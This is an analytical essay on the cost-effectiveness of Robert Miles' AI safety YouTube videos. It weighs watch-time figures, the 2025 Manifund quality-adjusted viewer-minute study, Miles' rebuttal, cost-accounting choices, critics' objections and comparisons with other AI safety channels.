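Views on Miles' own channel rose from about 20,000 a video in 2019 to more than 100,000 in 2020. A reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 report estimated that a year of his work drew 500,000 views, or about 80,000 hours of viewing. When Pour interviewed him in November 2023, the channel had 145,000 subscribers and its most popular video had about 600,000 views. Miles wrote in 2025 that people had watched his channel for 773,130 hours, or about 88 years.

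These figures don't show how many different people watched, because someone who has seen thirty of the videos adds at least thirty views. They also leave out Miles' AI videos on Computerphile, which he estimates people have watched for about twice as long in total as the videos on his own channel.

### Influence on careers

A donor who wants more people to work on AI safety needs to know how many viewers changed their plans, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Habryka wrote in 2020 that it would not surprise him if more than 15% of the people introduced to AI alignment in the previous year had discovered it through Miles' channel. This is weaker than an estimate, and he said he was very unsure how much engagement the views represented. The 15% also refers to everyone introduced to the subject, most of whom presumably never worked on it.

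Over three days in 2025, Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants for the funding platform Manifund, asked roughly 50 people which AI safety creators they watched or liked best. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in the field because of his videos. This surprised Abramovitch because Miles' view counts were not especially high.

Abramovitch had met about 46 of them at Mox, a San Francisco venue, and at a gathering called Taco Tuesday. He messaged the other four, who all worked in AI safety. He acknowledged that this skewed the sample towards San Francisco and people already close to the field. The answers are good evidence that Miles is famous in that group, but they can't show what share of his viewers changed career, because the sample wasn't drawn from his viewers. It is also unclear what the three would have done without the videos. Someone who enjoys a long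 video about instrumental convergence might well have found the same ideas in an essay a year later.

Other people in the field tell similar stories. Pour credits Miles with educating thousands of people, including many who now work in advocacy, policy or research, but gives no count. Drew Spartz, who makes the YouTube channel AI Species, wrote that a large share of people in AI safety cite Miles as their way in. But Michaël Trazzi has also met quite a few people who discovered the subject through his own podcast, The Inside View. These stories make it very likely that Miles brought some people into the field, but they don't show how many.

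A survey could give better evidence if it picked researchers at random and asked both where they first came across AI safety and what else pushed them towards it. Nonlinear's *How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on interviews with eleven people about their routes into the field, but they were not a random sample, and people who tried and failed to enter the field would be missing. Eleven is also too few to estimate what share came through YouTube.

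### The 2025 cost-effectiveness study

Abramovitch and Austin Chen, also of Manifund, wanted a common unit for comparing AI safety projects, like the measures of healthy life that charities use to compare health programmes. They started with YouTube because the data were easiest to get. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute, which is one minute of video watched by one person, multiplied by three scores:

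Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world scores 1, and people with more influence or a better chance of entering the field score higher.
- Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well it gets across and how important it is. The average Miles video scores 1 by definition. If Abramovitch would trade two minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, that video scores 0.5.
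- Qm is the alignment of the message with the assessor's values. It runs from 1, for exactly what the assessor wants viewers to hear, to −1 for the opposite.

If 100,000 people start a 12-minute video and watch a third of it on average, they watch 400,000 minutes in total. With an audience score of 4, a fidelity score of 0.5 and full marks for alignment, the adjusted total is 800,000. With the audience score of 12 that Abramovitch gave Miles, and full marks for fidelity and alignment, the same viewing would come to 4.8 million, so the scores can easily affect the total more than the viewing time does.

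Abramovitch had little data for Miles, who had missed his messages. He used a script to collect the views and length of each video, assumed that people watched 33% of it, and got 31.6 million viewer minutes. He estimated the cost as ten years of work at $100,000 a year. That gave about 32 minutes per dollar, or about 380 after adjusting for quality scores. Abramovitch and Austin Chen said good channels generally managed 150 to 300 adjusted minutes, so Miles did well even on these figures, mainly because of his audience score. As a benchmark, they estimated that a dollar could buy about 8 unadjusted minutes through YouTube advertising, or 10 by paying people the world's average wage to watch.

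Miles replied that his channel's watch time came to 46.4 million minutes, which is about 155 minutes per dollar if the cost is his $300,000 in grants. Including Computerphile, the total was 143.7 million, or 479 per dollar. He calculated that the study had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of up to 14.8.

### Testing the two estimates

Miles is right about his channel's minutes, because he took them from its recorded watch time, while Abramovitch had to guess. If the script covered the same videos, viewers watched about 48% of each one on average. That is higher than the 30 to 35% Spartz reported for his channel and the roughly 40% Trazzi reported for a good 12-minute video. Miles may have unusually attentive viewers, or the script may have missed some videos.

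The Computerphile figure is less reliable. Miles got it by running an adapted version of Abramovitch's script on a list of his videos there, so it presumably depends on the same 33% assumption. If people watched a quarter of each of those videos, the combined total would fall from 143.7 million minutes to about 120 million. Computerphile also has its own production costs, which Miles' grants didn't cover, and many of its regular viewers would have watched another computer science video instead. Miles also gave a lower total of 121.2 million minutes, or 404 minutes per dollar, which leaves out his earliest Computerphile videos because funding had not made them possible.

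Miles has the weaker case on cost. His $300,000 covers only grants, but he funded his early work himself, and the minutes include videos from that time. Abramovitch counted every creator's unpaid time as a cost, at a market rate. He argued that creators could otherwise improve their results by not paying themselves, although they could not do that forever. He also applied this rule to Trazzi, who had counted four weeks of work on a grant at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch counted thirteen, which raised the cost from $8,000 to $26,000.

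The $100,000 rate looks reasonable for Miles. His 2023 stipend was $71,000, and if that was about 70% of an industry salary, as the fund often aimed to pay, the full salary would be about $101,000. But he also spent time on podcasts, AISafety.info and advising other organisations, so not all of his working time should count as a cost of the videos.

Abramovitch made a clear mistake in leaving out the Computerphile minutes, because his ten years of costs include the period when Miles appeared only on that channel. With those minutes included, the $1 million works out to about 144 minutes per dollar. For Miles' own channel alone, eight years at the same rate would cost $800,000 and work out to 58 minutes per dollar.

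### Where the pledges fit

Neither estimate includes a figure for Patreon. One person who replied to Miles had assumed that the Long-Term Future Fund was not his main source of money. A critic of the fund's 2020 grant thought Miles's output was low for the investment, counting other support such as Patreon. Nobody in either discussion gave an amount.

Abramovitch and Austin Chen subtracted advertising and sponsorship revenue from a channel's costs, because the channel had earned it from its audience. Patreon pledges are harder to classify. Patrons pay because they like the videos, as customers do, but a pledge is also a donation because anyone can watch for free. The next table treats pledges first as revenue and then as donations. It assumes a made-up total of $100,000, roughly what 200 patrons would give in eight years at $5 a month.

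| Cost counted | Total | Minutes per dollar, own channel | Minutes per dollar, with Computerphile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money received, pledges offset | $300,000 | 155 | 479 |
| Money received, pledges as a cost | $400,000 | 116 | 359 |
| Ten years at market rates, pledges offset | $900,000 | 52 | 160 |
| Ten years at market rates, pledges as a cost | $1,000,000 | 46 | 144 |

When time is valued at market rates, the pledges add nothing to the cost, because they only help pay for time that the $1 million already includes. They matter more when the cost is measured by the money Miles received. If patrons had given as much as the grants did, the figure for his own channel would fall to 77 minutes per dollar.

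A patron should count the pledge as a cost, since the same $5 could have gone to another project. A grant-maker can reasonably subtract pledges from the cost, because other funders don't have to provide that money. About 50 to 150 minutes per dollar seems fair for Miles, though the upper part of the range depends on Computerphile. The estimate varies by a factor of about three depending on how costs are counted, and by another factor of about three depending on how Computerphile is treated.

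These figures are also averages over all the money, as the study acknowledged for every channel. At 100 minutes per dollar, a $5 pledge corresponds to more than eight hours of viewing, but an extra $5 would not necessarily have produced that much more, because Miles might have made the same video anyway. But he said in his reply that he clearly should have been spending more money, so his costs may have been low partly because he missed chances to make more or better videos.

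### Objections to the method

The study rated Trazzi's work poorly, which gave him a stake in the argument, but several of his objections were good. He thought people named Miles first mainly because Miles had been the earliest AI safety YouTuber and was one of the few who showed his face. He also suspected that Abramovitch had mistakenly inferred that people who watch Miles are valuable from the fact that valuable people watch him. Even if all 2,000 researchers in a field had watched a channel with 500,000 viewers, only one viewer in 250 would be a researcher.

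Abramovitch answered that people had named other creators too, though never first, and that his score didn't depend only on the poll. Many of Miles' viewers come from Computerphile and are young people who like technical problems. Trading firms such as Jane Street pay a lot to advertise to them. He and Chen had considered using income as a rough measure of audience quality, which would give an average American about 7, and by that standard 12 seemed low to him. This argument reasonably supports a high score, but doesn't show that it should be 12. Even a commenter who praised the study thought 12 might be too high.

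Another commenter, Michael Dickens, doubted that value rises evenly with minutes watched, because a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. He suggested using the logarithm of minutes, which would make an hour worth about six times as much as two minutes. Abramovitch thought the value of extra minutes fell much less than that. He was fairly sure he would rather have five or six million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. That would make an hour worth at least 17 to 20 times as much as two minutes, compared with 30 if value rose evenly. He pointed out that people often need one to three years of contact with effective altruism before they make a big career change. If that is also true of AI safety, Miles' regular viewers may be worth more than a larger number of people who each see one clip. But nobody outside YouTube can easily tell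 how the minutes are split between these two groups.

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) proposed counting actions instead of minutes watched. He multiplied views by the three quality scores and by the share of views that led to an action the video had asked for. His best example was a video from a small channel, Siliconversations, that urged viewers to email their political representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A Rational Animations video made with the campaign group ControlAI had 1.4 million views, but Trazzi understood from people at both organisations that it produced far fewer emails.

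Abramovitch agreed that donors ultimately want to buy action and treated minutes as a proxy for it. Trazzi conceded that his formula could be short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. This matters in Miles' case because an email takes seconds and is easy to count, while a student who watched him in 2018 might have started a research job in 2024 without telling him. The effect of Miles' 2025 career-advice video would be simpler to test, because the video links to advice from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Trazzi suggested that 80,000 Hours check whether its traffic had risen, but had no result himself.

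Surveys could also measure the videos' effect. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which mostly works through newspapers, reported that an average of 22% of people lastingly changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk after seeing its material. His group had already tried the method on some YouTube videos. A similar survey of Miles' viewers would reveal more than further refining the estimates of minutes watched.

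### Comparison with other channels

Dickens also recalculated the study's results as views per dollar, a measure that doesn't depend on the quality scores or on how much a long video is worth.

| Channel | Cost in the study | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | $126,000 | 36 |
| AI Species | $200,000 | 35 |
| Robert Miles AI Safety | $1,000,000 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | $4,395,132 | 5 |

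Rational Animations had the most views of any channel in the study, but Abramovitch said it had spent more than all the others combined. It ranked eighth with or without the quality scores. Trazzi was surprised that such a well-made channel ranked so low, and thought its audience score of 4 was too far below Miles' 12. Abramovitch replied that the ranking mostly reflected the channel's spending.

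At market rates, Miles and Rational Animations get a similar number of views per dollar. Counting only his grants would put Miles far ahead, at about 23 views per dollar, but the grants cover only part of his costs, while the Rational Animations figure includes all of the studio's. Miles also narrates Rational Animations' videos, so he can take some credit for its success.

Miles compares less favorably with AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours. Its figures come almost entirely from one video, which cost $126,000 including staff time. According to *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, the channel's announcement of its next video, the first one had reached 6 million views and was still gaining more. Miles' entire channel had about 7 million when Dickens made his calculation. A member of the AI in Context team warned that one hit was a poor guide to later videos, whereas Miles has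 a long record. The hit also came in 2025, when the public was much more interested in AI than when Miles started.

In 2020, a commenter guessed that building an audience like Miles' would cost at least $300,000 a year. At that rate, three years of work would cost about three times as much as all of his known grants. The guess was reasonable at the time, but AI in Context later found a large audience with one well-funded video, which weakens the argument that Miles' audience would be very expensive to replace. It is unclear whether AI in Context's audience would stay for several years of technical explanation.

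Another commenter thought the fund should compare the grant with what would happen without it, not with an imaginary Miles who made more videos. On that view, a slow creator is still worth funding if the money would do less good elsewhere.

### The case that outreach could do harm

All these comparisons assume that more viewing is better. In 2020 Habryka saw at least a 5% risk that the field's growth was harmful. If harmful growth would do as much damage as useful growth would do good, a 5% risk removes about a tenth of the expected benefit. The damage would have to be 19 times as large as the good to cancel the expected benefit completely, or four times as large if the risk were 20%.

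The study's formula can represent a harmful message with a negative Qm. It is less suited to Habryka's worry that an accurate message might bring in too many people at once. Abramovitch noted that an audience score could in theory be negative, but suggested ignoring the possibility. If the score were negative, a cheap and popular channel would do more damage per dollar than an expensive one that few people watched.

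Miles' care with the facts reduces some of the risk. An EA Funds employee defended the 2020 grant by arguing that most YouTubers would distort the ideas badly enough to do more harm than good, but that Miles was nuanced enough to avoid this. If outreach turned out to be harmful, Miles could stop making videos and take down the old ones, but he could do nothing about the viewers who had already joined the field.
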